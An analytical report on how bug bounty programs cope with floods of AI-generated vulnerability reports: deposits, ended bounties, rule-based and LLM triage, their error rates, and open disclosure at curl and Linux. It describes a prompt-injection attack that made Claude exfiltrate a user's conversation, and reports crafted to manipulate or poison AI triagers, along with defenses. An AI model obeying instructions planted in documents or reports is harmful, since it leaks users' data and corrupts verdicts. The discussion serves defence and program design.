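A $100 deposit is a minor inconvenience for an engineer at a large company but can be more than a week's income for a student in a poor country. The money is also tied up until someone reads the report, so the number of reports a researcher can have pending depends on how much money they have. A researcher with 50 findings, as Bynario had, would need $5,000 to send them all at once. HackenProof offers account credit for urgent reports to the 100 highest-ranked researchers on its platform, but newcomers are more likely to need it.

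Some senders of junk reports can easily afford to pay. Bugcrowd suspected some security companies of collecting triage verdicts to train AI models, and for them $50 is a low price for several hours of an expert's judgment. Criminals can pay with stolen cards, much as spammers could have used hijacked computers to solve email puzzles.

Payment also makes anonymous reporting harder. Cantina now takes deposits through Stripe, a payment company that identifies its customers. A cryptocurrency payment doesn't carry a name, but it leaves a permanent public record that anyone who identifies the wallet can follow. International sanctions can prevent people in some countries from paying.

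Deposits give the recipient a reason to reject good reports. A program that offers $500 already saves that amount when it wrongly rejects a valid report, and keeping a $50 deposit raises the gain to $550. A project that pays no bounties saves nothing by rejecting a report, so a deposit would give it a financial reason it didn't have before. Cohen points out that swindlers could set up fake projects full of security holes, collect payments from reporters and never pay a bounty.

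The existing rules leave some room for abuse. At Code4rena, the developer that would owe the bounty usually judges the report, and the platform closes any report the developer hasn't answered in 14 days. The rules don't say whether the reporter then gets the deposit back. Reporters can appeal, but Code4rena appoints other judges only if the developer agrees. HackenProof counts a report as valid only once the program has paid for it, so if the program refuses to pay, the reporter loses the fee as well as the bounty.

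A commenter on Cohen's article suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity. The recipient of a report would then gain nothing by rejecting it, and the same is true if the money is destroyed, as the Ethereum Foundation does. But the foundation also charges people whose reports are accurate. Someone whose only reward is $20 worth of credit would lose money on a perfect report if they had to pay even $20. A program could return deposits for honest reports and destroy the rest. Code4rena, HackenProof and Cantina don't say what happens to the money they keep.

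curl considered charging before it ended its bounty. A refundable fee would probably slow the reports significantly, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops*, but it seemed hostile for a project that tries to be as open as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it, and he added that "managing money is painful." For a small volunteer team, collecting deposits and arguing about refunds could use up much of the time that the deposits were supposed to save.

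### Stopping payment at curl and Google

Ending rewards is much easier than introducing charges. With no deposit, replacing a $500 reward with credit worth $20 raises the threshold from 0.2% to 5%. This should discourage people who send hundreds of guesses in the hope of one payment, but not people who want credit, want to help or are promoting a security product.

Baseless reports to curl almost disappeared within two months after the project stopped paying bounties. The Zcash Community Grants Committee cited curl's experience when it closed its own bounty later in 2026. The committee kept its private reporting channel open but said it could no longer reward a "disclosure lottery."

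Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, launched in 2022, pays for reports of flaws in software that Google publishes, such as the Go programming language. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Google's March warning about a surge of AI-generated reports. Some described a made-up way to trigger a vulnerability, while others identified real coding mistakes in places where they hardly affected security.

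*Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) describes how Google tightened its rules in stages. In March, Google began asking for stronger evidence of memory errors in its two most important groups of projects. Reporters had to trigger the error through an existing automated test or point to a fix that the maintainers had already accepted. In April, Google stopped giving money or credit for product vulnerabilities in its two less important groups.

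On October 1, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports to its open-source bug bounty program. It said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that the "vast majority" were not valid, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The program still takes reports about how Google builds and distributes its open-source software, such as reports of exposed passwords that would let an attacker publish a fake version. Separate programs handle flaws closely linked to Google's cloud and AI products, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

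### Why the comparison does not isolate the effect of money

Ending payments may not explain why curl stopped receiving junk reports while Google, which kept paying, was flooded with them. Curl also moved its reporting channel on the day it stopped paying, and models were improving quickly over the same months. In April, 27 other projects told Stenberg that they too were getting more good reports, and they are unlikely to have all ended a bounty within a few weeks of each other.

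Reporters also took up AI quickly where rewards were not cut. Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, pays several hundred thousand dollars a year in bounties. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) records that the share of reports to the company made with AI's help rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by the spring, based on what reporters said. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes new filters on bounty platforms, and HackerOne was relying more on reputation thresholds.

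curl and Google may not even have received very different mail. Even after its slop disappeared, curl was mostly receiving ordinary bugs and other reports that weren't vulnerabilities. If Google counts a harmless coding mistake as invalid, it could look at the same mix and say that the vast majority of reports were not valid. Google hasn't published the counts that would settle this.

Google's April change might offer a better test. From then until October, the program paid for product vulnerabilities in some projects and not in others, while reporters had the same models and used the same channel. If invalid reports fell much more in the unpaid projects, money would be a likely reason. Some guessers would presumably have moved to the projects that still paid, which would exaggerate the difference, and Google had also asked for stronger evidence in the most important projects. The test would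 still be more informative than comparing Google with curl. Google could run it with its own records, and HackerOne could do the same with the many programs on its platform.

On current evidence, ending payment probably deterred some people from sending curl guesses, but it did not stop the total number of reports from rising.

The formula helps to explain why. If credit for a valid report is worth $20 and the effort is worth $1, a report needs a 5% chance of being valid to be worth submitting. If AI reduces the effort to 10 cents, a 0.5% chance is enough. Better models also find more flaws that are likely to be real, which were already worth reporting without a bounty.

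### When the valid reports cost too much

Some programs cut their rewards because they received too many reports of real flaws. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for flaws in widely used open-source software since 2012, suspended new submissions in 2026. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, leading software companies funded the program, which had awarded more than $1.5 million. About 80% of the money went to people who found flaws and 20% to the work of fixing them. HackerOne said that AI had made discovery faster and broader, and that the balance between finding flaws and fixing them had changed.

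That suspension is therefore weak evidence about slop. The program was paying outsiders to create work for maintainers, most of whom received much less for doing it. This made sense when flaws were hard to find. Once maintainers have more real flaws than they can fix, paying for another discovery mostly lengthens their backlog.

In May 2026, TYPO3, which makes free software for managing websites, stopped paying for flaws in extensions so that it could concentrate its bounty on the core software. On September 9 it ended the bounty because it had spent the year's budget. It still investigates reports and credits researchers. Payments for reports used up the budget, so some of the pressure presumably came from valid ones.

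Richer companies can adjust the size of their rewards instead. SecurityWeek reports that Google cut some of its Chrome browser rewards to a tenth of their former level but still offers up to $250,000 for a complete attack on the browser. Google expects its bounty programs to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million they paid in 2025. OpenAI has raised its top reward. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, says the new maximum is for exceptional critical findings. Paying less for flaws that a scanner can find and more for rare ones is sensible when flaws have become easier to find, though a very large reward also makes it more tempting to submit reports that are unlikely to qualify.

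Google also directs reporters to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays between $100 and $15,000 for security improvements to open-source code. It pays only after a patch has stayed in the project for a month. This moves some of the reward money from finding flaws to fixing them, and a guess is unlikely to earn anything. However, maintainers still have to review the patches, and a user who can describe a serious problem but can't fix it gets nothing.

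Low rewards are riskiest where a flaw is worth a lot to a thief. Stenberg accepted that ending curl's bounty would drive away some skilled professionals. At Zcash, where an attacker might be able to steal or forge money, a forum member warned that people who find flaws will exploit them or sell them elsewhere if the project doesn't pay. The stated purpose of the $10,000 minimum for critical bugs in one Immunefi program is to discourage researchers from withholding reports. Even if a program received many accurate reports for free, someone could still withhold the most valuable flaw, and the program's statistics wouldn't show it.

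## Triage by fixed rules and the real flaws it rejects

A program that can't reduce the number of reports can still make them quicker to sort. Playbook triage does this with fixed rules, such as a list of excluded report types, a set of required fields and a maximum number of attempts to reproduce the failure. The triager only has to decide whether a report breaks a rule, which is much easier than deciding whether an attacker could do harm.

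Exclusion lists are a familiar kind of fixed rule. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for example, excludes denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working, and missing security settings on cookies. Scanners can report missing cookie settings in bulk, and few of these findings matter. Other rules set deadlines. HackerOne closes a report as "informative" if a program asks for more information and doesn't get it within 30 days.

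Triage by fixed rules is attractive when reports flood in. *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) describes the workload of someone who sorts security reports for Node.js and gets 20 to 40 a week, almost all written by AI. Reviewing them at three hours each would take 60 to 120 hours a week. Checking a report against a list takes minutes and requires little knowledge of the product, so a company can give the job to a contractor or a language model.

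Rules should also make triage more consistent, because two people with the same list should usually reach the same verdict. Consistency is less certain with a language model. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which models changed their verdicts on whether code was vulnerable after the researchers renamed its variables, even though the code did the same thing.

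### The two error rates

A playbook can reject a real report (a false negative) or pass an invalid one. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, 50 of them are real, and experts spend three hours on each report that passes. A lenient rule passes 90% of the real reports and 10% of the invalid ones. A strict rule passes 60% of the real reports and 1% of the invalid ones.

| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
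| Real reports passed | 45 | 30 |
| Invalid reports passed | 95 | about 10 |
| Reports for experts to examine | 140 | about 40 |
| Share of those that are real | 32% | 76% |
| Expert hours | 420 | about 120 |
| Real reports rejected | 5 | 20 |

Without a rule, the experts would need 3,000 hours, so both rules save a lot of work. The strict one also scores better on the measures a program normally tracks, since the experts have fewer reports to read and three-quarters of those describe real flaws. The 20 lost flaws don't show up in those measures because nobody examines them.

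The better rule depends on how much time the experts have. With less than about 280 hours, they find more real flaws under the strict rule, because under the lenient one they run out of time partway through the queue. With more than 280 hours, they find more under the lenient rule. If they have the full 420 hours, they find 15 more flaws than under the strict rule but spend 300 more hours, or 20 hours per additional flaw. Each real flaw also took 20 hours in the earlier example of a quiet channel with three reports a week.

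A strict rule rejects more real flaws as the share of real reports rises. If 250 of the 1,000 reports were real, which is close to HackerOne's recent share, the same rule would reject 100 real flaws. A project that wrote its triage rules while it was getting a lot of slop should therefore revisit them when the slop declines, as it did at curl in the spring of 2026.

### Why unusual flaws are the likeliest losses

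People base exclusion rules on reports they have rejected before. These rules work well on similar reports, but badly when a researcher finds a new use for an excluded issue. Many serious attacks combine steps that are harmless on their own, and a triager who recognizes one excluded step may stop reading there. A completely new type of flaw may not fit the reporting form, and triagers have no past decisions to compare it with.

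Acceptance rates can have the same effect. *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI agent that Elastic, a search and security software company, built to triage its bounty reports. The agent requires stronger evidence in categories where Elastic has accepted few reports. This is statistically sound for typical reports. Suppose a certain kind of evidence is 20 times as common in real reports as in invalid ones. A report with that evidence has a 95% chance of being real in a category where half of all reports are real, but only a 29% chance where 2% are. But when a report describes a new kind of attack, its category's past acceptance rate is a poor guide to whether it is real.

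No one seems to have published a comparison of how often triage wrongly rejects novel flaws and familiar ones, so this argument is unconfirmed. The best-documented mistakes are consistent with it.

### Zendesk and Claude

In 2024 Daniel, a 15-year-old bug hunter, found a way to read support tickets at companies that used Zendesk's customer-service software. Every ticket had its own reply address, which contained the ticket number, and the numbers ran in sequence. An attacker could send that address an email forged to look as if it came from the customer, and copy in their own address. Zendesk would then add the attacker to the ticket and show them its whole history.

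HackerOne, which handled triage for Zendesk, rejected the report a week later. Its reply, quoted in Plugin Vulnerabilities (2024), called the issue "explicitly out of scope" and pointed to an exclusion for "SPF, DKIM, DMARC issues". SPF, DKIM and DMARC check that an email really comes from its stated sender. The exclusion makes sense for routine scanner reports that a domain lacks one of them, but Daniel had used forged email to reach confidential data.

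Daniel asked for Zendesk's own staff to look at the report, but a HackerOne mediator reviewed it instead. The second reply, which appears in CX Today's *Hacker Exposes Zendesk Security Flaw, Accesses Confidential Customer Info*, conceded that unauthorized access to tickets was serious but still applied the exclusion because the root cause was forged email. The triagers had used a rule about bounties to decide what to investigate. The policy listed such issues as ineligible for a bounty, and a commenter on Daniel's account pointed out that this doesn't put them out of scope.

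Daniel then worked out how to use the flaw to enter companies' private Slack workspaces, which he hadn't known when he wrote to Zendesk. He spent about a week warning affected companies one by one. Zendesk reopened his report, presumably because some of them had complained, and confirmed a fix on July 2, two months after he submitted his report. The companies paid him more than $50,000 in total, but Zendesk paid him nothing, saying he had broken HackerOne's disclosure rules by telling Zendesk's customers. NVD (2024), the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw as CVE-2024-49193.

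A similar mistake in October 2025 involved Anthropic's assistant Claude. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack that used Claude's ability to run code and connect to a short list of approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own interface for developers. An attacker could hide instructions in a document, and when a user asked Claude to summarize it, Claude would copy the user's last conversation into a file and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account.

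The blog's author, Johann Rehberger, reported the attack through HackerOne on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Anthropic's bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful output, and the attack did start by getting Claude to follow instructions it should have ignored, but it ended in the theft of private data, which the default network settings made possible. Anthropic did not tell Rehberger that such flaws were in scope until after he had published his findings, according to SecurityWeek. The company said that it should not have closed the report and blamed a hiccup in its process.

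Both triagers seem to have classified the report by the attacker's technique and paid too little attention to the result. An exclusion can guard against this by specifying a harmless result as well as a technique. An exclusion for "missing email-authentication settings, with no access to data shown" would have covered the scanner findings but not Daniel's report.

The ordinary appeal process corrected neither mistake. Zendesk changed course after Daniel warned its customers, and Anthropic did so after Rehberger published his findings. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, mentions another report that was reopened under public pressure, this one about a flaw that let attackers run code through AMD's software. We can't infer from these cases how common wrong closures are, because they come from people who were sure enough to keep going and whose flaws were serious enough to attract attention.

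### Closed without a verdict

Many reports are neither rejected nor properly examined. Liu and colleagues looked at 160 AI-discovered reports that open-source projects had closed within 90 days. The maintainers had given no clear verdict on 96 of them, and 71 of those had no follow-up comment.

Fewer than one in five AI-discovered reports received a reply. In the first 30 days, maintainers took an average of 0.93 actions per AI-discovered report, such as running a test or asking a question, compared with 2.00 for reports with no sign of AI. They explicitly rejected about 12% of AI-discovered reports, compared with 28% of reports with no sign of AI.

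This is good evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show how many of the neglected reports were real. Among AI-discovered reports that got a verdict, 68% were valid. At that rate, about 48 of the 71 silent closures would be real bugs. The true number is probably lower, because maintainers are likely to respond first to the reports that look most convincing. Some of the 71 may also have been closed because the bug was quietly fixed or the reporter withdrew the claim. Most reports in the study concern ordinary bugs, so few of the real bugs among the 71 would be vulnerabilities.

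Liu's team suggests that maintainers have little reason to pursue a possible bug that an AI found by reading code and no user has run into. That is understandable, but closing the report makes it look as though somebody has dealt with it. A label such as "not examined" would be more accurate and would let someone else investigate it.

### Language models as triagers

Companies increasingly have a language model apply the playbook. Zheng and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 are unusual in reporting both error rates. The table applies the rates they measured for information-disclosure reports to 1,000 reports, 50 of them real.

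| What GPT-5 received | Real reports rejected | Invalid reports passed | Total passed to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 6 (13%) | 672 (71%) | 715 |
| Report and list of covered systems | 12 (23%) | 634 (67%) | 672 |
| Report and similar past reports | 5 (11%) | 137 (14%) | 181 |
| Report, list and past reports | 10 (21%) | 130 (14%) | 170 |

With past reports to guide it, GPT-5's results came close to those of the lenient rule in the earlier example. Adding the list of covered systems, a typical playbook rule, nearly doubled the number of real reports GPT-5 rejected and saved the experts very little work. The researchers suspect such lists are too general to be useful. A newer model might apply them more sensibly, but a program that adds a rule shouldn't assume it will remove only junk.

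Elastic tested its own agent on 764 old reports. The agent agreed with the human decision 85% of the time and typically cost about $2 per report. Agreement is a weak measure when most reports are invalid. If humans reject 85% of reports, a program that rejects everything also agrees with them 85% of the time.

Elastic also used a sample of 300 reports to improve the agent over five rounds. Accuracy rose from 75% to 84%, and precision, the share of the agent's acceptances that humans had also accepted, rose from 52% to 68%. Elastic doesn't say what share of the real reports the agent rejected, and we can't calculate it from these figures without knowing how many reports were valid. The agent missed about a tenth of the real flaws if 31% of the sample was valid, but half of them if 22% was.

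When Elastic moved from the sample to its full history of more than 3,300 reports, it found problems that hadn't appeared in the sample. The agent had been too strict with reports of cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. Elastic added examples from past reports and adjusted the thresholds for individual categories, but it hasn't published the agent's error rate on real flaws before or after these changes.

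A person at Elastic makes the final decision on every report, but the company seems too optimistic in concluding that the agent's accuracy therefore affects efficiency and not safety. The agent is meant to let an engineer decide in minutes, and an engineer in a hurry may accept a well-argued case for rejection. The agent also receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI has marked for validation. If each filter passes 90% of real reports and their mistakes are independent, only 81% get through both.

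HackerOne has automated more of the final decision. In early 2026 it still described its AI's recommendations as support for human judgment. The company's *How Hai Triage Works* now describes an agent that usually reviews a new report within 5 to 15 minutes and can close it without waiting for a person. According to Lee, agents process close to half of all reports, mostly clear duplicates, spam and other simple cases, and are at least as accurate on them as human analysts.

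Lee gives no error rate, and even a very low one could matter at this scale. If agents closed 500 of 1,000 reports and 99% of those closures were correct, they would close five valid reports. If 5% of the 1,000 reports were valid, those five would be a tenth of the valid ones.

Other platforms' claims are just as hard to interpret. Bugcrowd advertises 98% confidence in finding duplicates and 98% accuracy in identifying critical vulnerabilities. If only 2% of reports are critical, a tool that never labels a report critical would also be 98% accurate. Intigriti's *How Triage Assist is raising the bar in crowdsourced security* claims that its tool is most accurate at recognizing out-of-scope reports, the judgment that went wrong at Zendesk and Anthropic.

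Another weakness of all these comparisons with past decisions is that they treat the human verdict as correct. A model that repeated HackerOne's mistake on the Zendesk report would have been marked right. Zheng's team found signs that this matters. Among reports that one of their models rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from people with high reputations and 31% of those from everyone else. The model may have missed good work by experienced researchers, or the reviewers may have been too generous to them.

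### Severity ratings and missing proof

Models also make mistakes when ranking reports by urgency. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, had eight models rate 240 real reports on the standard 0-to-10 severity scale. Without extra training, the best model assigned the right severity level to just under 50% of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39%. Every model overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports, however the researchers worded the request. When given one worked example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

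Feng and colleagues trace many of these errors to the reporter's own account. A reporter writes that a flaw could lead to a takeover, and the model rates it as though the takeover had happened. The models in the main test are old, but a more recent one made the same kind of mistake in a small follow-up. Overrating a minor flaw pushes other reports down the queue, and a serious one near the bottom of a long queue may wait as long as if the triager had rejected it.

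A triage tool can reduce wrong rejections if it has to prove a report invalid before closing it. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes such a tool at the software company Splunk. The tool can mark a report as a duplicate only if it shares a root cause with another report and affects the same operation. It can mark behavior as intended only if the documentation, code, configuration or a test confirms this. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the tool leaves the case open for a person. Nitu says the tool can work up to 20 times as fast as manual triage but gives no error rates. Nitu also argues that a figure such as "99% confidence" means nothing unless people know what it is a percentage of.

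Some automated tools treat missing evidence as proof that nothing is wrong. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examines programs that use AI to search code for flaws. One of them, raptor, can drop a real flaw that its model has found if no other analysis engine covers that code, yet it would have reported the same flaw if the model had labeled it only suspicious. Another, ai-sast, accepts a finding only when the model's reply begins with "TRUE", so it treats a reply in an unexpected format as no finding. A triage system built this way would lose real reports that no one had judged invalid.

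### Reports written to manipulate the triager

An automated triager reads reports from strangers, who can include instructions telling the model to raise the severity, approve a payment or skip a check. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on its system because anyone who can file a report can try it.

Elastic and Splunk both try to limit what a successful attack could achieve. Elastic's agent can't post public messages or contact the reporter, and it has no access to the password-like token that controls the company's HackerOne account. A separate AI review assesses each report before it is given the first analysis. Nitu's tool treats everything in a report, including attachments and linked pages, as evidence to check and never as an instruction.

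A reporter can also influence the model without instructing it. Early versions of Elastic's agent adopted the report's wording without checking it independently in over 30% of analyses, so calling a finding critical may be enough to have it treated as more serious. Reporters have always exaggerated, but a model has the same weakness with every report it reads, and anyone with several accounts can test which phrases work.

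People can also manipulate a triager into rejecting valid reports. Elastic worries that they will send reports meant to gradually shift what its agent considers valid. For example, someone could submit many false reports that resemble a real flaw, so that the agent learns to dismiss the real one. This wouldn't work yet, because the agent doesn't learn from the outcomes of reports. But Elastic plans to feed human decisions back into the system, and will then have to check what it learns.

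### Measuring what the rules reject

The most direct way to count false negatives is to have an expert carefully examine a random sample of rejected reports, ideally without knowing they were rejected. A small sample can miss every false negative. In the strict example, about 2% of rejected reports describe real flaws, so a sample of 100 would have a 12% chance of containing none of them. Under the lenient rule, only about 0.6% do, and the chance rises to 56%.

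Finding no real flaws in 100 rejected reports is therefore only mildly reassuring, because the result would still be compatible with up to 3% of rejections being real. In the strict example, that is about 28 of the 960 rejections, more than half of all the real flaws. At three hours per report, checking the sample would also take 300 hours, all the time the strict rule saved over the lenient one. A small team could spread the work over a year by checking a few rejections a week and recording which rule rejected each report. Elastic's sample hid failures in particular categories, so the team should check some rejections from every important rule, and more from rules that exclude a whole type of attack.

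Planting test reports takes less work, because the program's staff already know the right answers. A manager can rewrite reports of confirmed but unpublished flaws, submit them from unfamiliar accounts and count how many get through. Published flaws make poor tests because a language model may have memorized them. Thirty planted reports would measure the strict rule's 40% rejection rate to within about 18 percentage points. But somebody has already recognized each planted flaw, so the results will probably look better than the channel's record on novel ones.

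Appeals provide further evidence if someone independent of the first decision reviews them. At HackerOne, a researcher can send an automatically closed report back to a person by commenting on it. Other appeal routes are narrower. Under GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)*, support staff must send complaints back to the HackerOne thread rather than attempt a second review. Under its *Policy on Re-Evaluation of Closed Reports*, HackenProof will not reconsider the bounty for a report more than three months after the report was closed as informative.

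The number of successful appeals is only a minimum count of wrongful rejections, because many people give up after a rejection and some AI-discovered reports have nobody behind them who would appeal. But a chatbot can write an appeal as easily as a report, so allowing unlimited appeals could bring the flood back. It seems reasonable to require an appeal to include something new, such as a better reproducer or an explanation of why the rule doesn't apply.

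A program can also compare every newly confirmed vulnerability with its closed reports. This takes little work, and a match shows which rule rejected a real flaw. Nitu tracks reopened cases, changed verdicts and reports that the tool wrongly matched to an earlier one. Comparing new vulnerabilities with closed reports should work better now that many people search the same code with similar tools, since a rejected flaw is more likely to be reported again. It works worst for the unusual flaws that rules are most likely to reject, because another honest researcher may not find them for years.

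None of these checks covers reports that never reached triage, such as those that Apple's quota blocked. A triager following a playbook can also record a flaw as "not reproducible" after too few attempts, especially when the flaw is a jailbreak that works only some of the time. A second reviewer who makes the same number of attempts may well reach the same wrong conclusion.

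## Limiting intake and handling minor reports in public

Better triage does little to help a team whose reports mostly describe real problems, because someone still has to fix them. The team can limit the hours it spends on reports, decide which ones can wait, or let outsiders do some of the work. The curl project has tried all three in 2026.

### curl's month off

Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would not accept vulnerability reports through any channel from July 1 to August 3. The public bug tracker stayed open, and the team delayed its next release by two weeks to leave time for the backlog. Customers with paid support contracts could still get help, but anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August or buy a contract.

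curl assigns its own CVE numbers, and organizations that do so must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg went ahead anyway, reasoning that the body above curl in the CVE system could assign a number in an emergency. Nobody needed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*. One report reached his private email, and he ignored it. No company bought a support contract because of the pause, which he took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried, though some may not have heard about it. He didn't know whether attackers had gained anything, but said it would surprise him.

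The team feared a rush of reports when it reopened. Reports had been arriving at more than one a day in late May, so 33 days of saved-up findings could have meant over 30 extra reports. The first report came within 30 minutes, but *Daniel's week* of August 8, 2026 counts only seven that week, including one confirmed low-severity vulnerability. Reports were still infrequent a week later.

Some of the missing reports were probably minor findings that people lost interest in, which saved everyone work. Others may have been serious findings that people gave up on reporting, and curl would have no way of knowing. The pause let tired people rest but didn't give them more hours afterwards. By early September the team had an extensive queue again, mostly from the security company Aisle, and it stopped assessing reports for a few days to get its release right, according to *Daniel's week* of September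 5, 2026. In October, reports reached ten a day.

### Limits on hours and open contributions

The logging library Log4j received 32 reports through its bug bounty between July 2024 and November 2025, then 50 in the next three months. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, a maintainer posting as ppkarwasz proposed that each maintainer decide how much time to spend on reports, and planned to spend no more than 20% of their own Log4j time on them. The team would quickly sort the reports and give serious ones immediate attention, while questionable ones might wait weeks or months.

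Most of the reports Log4j received were slop, and perhaps one in twenty described even a minor real issue. At that rate, two or three of the 50 reports described real flaws, so making most reports wait a long time did little harm. If half the reports had been real, the same cap would have protected the volunteers just as well but left many more flaws waiting. The cap also depends on a quick first judgment, and a triager in a hurry is likely to put an unusual flaw in the slow queue. The Apache Software Foundation's *Lessons from Log4Shell* puts the bounty's total at 140 reports, so they kept arriving after February.

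curl limits contributions as well. In October it cut the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that one person can have open at once to two. Stenberg says that AI-aided changes had risen steeply over the previous month, and he suspects that some contributors didn't understand the code their agents had written. The limit applies whether or not they used AI. It doesn't stop anyone from reporting a flaw, and a contributor can send another change as soon as the team has dealt with one.

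### Minor vulnerabilities in the open

Because of October's surge, the curl team also decided to stop handling most vulnerabilities in private. Stenberg (2026) announced the new policy in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Since October 26, reporters have had to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in the project's public tracker on GitHub, while high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne.

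A reporter who is unsure how severe a curl flaw is can start on HackerOne. If the curl team rates the flaw below high, it asks the reporter to refile on GitHub, then closes the original report as "informative" and publishes it. HackerOne doesn't count informative reports in its scores, so researchers can't build a record there by finding real but minor vulnerabilities in curl.

A maintainer adds the label `vuln:ASSESS` to every GitHub issue that might affect security. Anyone can comment while the team decides. The maintainers then replace the label with `vuln:NONE`, `vuln:LOW` or `vuln:MEDIUM`. They treat a `vuln:NONE` issue as an ordinary bug, and they give each confirmed vulnerability a CVE number and an advisory. Anyone who disagrees with the decision can explain why in the issue, and Stenberg promises to reassess if the argument is reasonable and convincing.

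The curl team still judges these objections itself, but people who disagree can also turn to the CVE system. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, describes how MITRE, which runs that system, repeatedly asked curl to justify refusing a CVE number. The flaw mattered only under several unlikely conditions, including an application using a server name that began with a dot and an attacker running an impostor server for that name. curl kept giving the same answer and linking to its public discussion of the report.

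Public handling also makes a wrong verdict less harmful. When HackerOne rejected the Zendesk report, only the reporter and a few reviewers could see the mistake. A flaw that curl wrongly labels `vuln:NONE` stays visible, and the team still intends to fix it as a bug. But a security issue can go unnoticed if nobody labels it, and many reporters now don't mention security in the title.

### The argument against secrecy

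The case for handling minor flaws in public has four premises:

- Many people can find the same flaw with similar AI tools, so keeping one report secret does little to keep the flaw from attackers.
- Private handling takes time that maintainers don't have.
- Most reported flaws are minor, so attackers gain little from reading about them.
- Openness brings in people who can help, and lets reporters see what others have already sent.

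In his announcement, Stenberg justifies the policy by citing the shortage of time, the low severity of most reports and the hope of outside help. He says that over 90% of submissions in recent years could quickly be rated below high severity. That figure includes reports that were wrong, so it doesn't show how serious the real flaws were. Stenberg gives better evidence in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), where he says that every vulnerability found in the last few years was low or medium severity, though the team has since rated September's flaw high. A project with a larger share of severe flaws would get less relief from the same policy.

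The claim that others will find the same flaw comes mostly from Linux kernel developers. In May, Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Documentation* that the same issue was being reported up to three times within two days. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, writing as greg k-h (2026), saw different groups report the same issue in the few days it takes to merge a fix. But Tarreau, who helps run the kernel's security list, thought it only "99.9% true" that AI-found bugs aren't secret. He wrote that skill with the tool matters a lot and that luck matters even more.

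The duplicate rate at Akrites, the Linux Foundation's hub for AI-found vulnerabilities, suggests more caution about assuming that someone else has also found a flaw that AI found. If 30 of every 100 reports repeat another one in the pool, the 100 reports describe 70 different flaws. At most 30 of those flaws can have been reported more than once, so at least 40 were reported only once. Others may have found those 40 and kept quiet, as an attacker would.

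In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who has coordinated vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, presents both sides of the debate over embargoes. So many reports are arriving that handling them privately leads to more accidental leaks. Developers also use public AI services to write secret fixes, which may reveal the flaw to the service. Colleagues who want to keep embargoes replied that some business contracts forbid the service from learning from customers' prompts, and that new data takes about six months to reach a model, longer than the projects' 90-day limit on secrecy. They added that AI searches are slow and expensive, and that someone with enough time and money could always have found any vulnerability. Stanley still supports embargoes but keeps reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary ones.

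The burden of secrecy is easier to establish. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) explains that maintainers working under an embargo have to remember who knows what about each flaw. They can't put the fix in the public code repository, run the usual automated tests on it or ask the community to review it. Big companies employ teams for this work and still make mistakes, while open-source volunteers do it for free. Bressers thinks embargoes made sense when people reported a few hundred vulnerabilities a year, but not now that a few hundred new CVEs appear every day.

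Bressers supports curl's policy and wants other projects to adopt something similar. He accepts that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers, but says attackers are already doing well and that people should ask what would help developers. This is a fair point about what volunteers owe users, since they give their software away without any guarantee, but it doesn't show that users will be safe. Bressers describes his predictions about public handling as speculation.

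Stenberg admits that public handling won't reduce the work on each report, but it may spread the work among more people. He also hopes it will lead to better fixes. Whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, researchers run the fixes through AI models to look for gaps and similar mistakes, and he would like them to do so before the release.

### Linux's rule for bugs found with AI

Linus Torvalds proposed going further than curl later did. He wrote that AI-found bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). On a private list, reporters can't see what others have sent, so maintainers spend their time on duplicates and on pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, noted that the maintainers of BIND, Unbound and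 PowerDNS, three major programs for looking up internet addresses, seemed to agree.

By September 2026 the Linux kernel's instructions for reporters, *Security bugs*, included the rule that anyone who used AI to identify a bug must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The reporter should mention that a reproducer exists without posting it, so that maintainers can ask for it privately. Kroah-Hartman had wanted full reproducers kept private. Tarreau noted that this requires a second message to the maintainers. People still report bugs found without AI to the maintainers privately, and the kernel team can withhold a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

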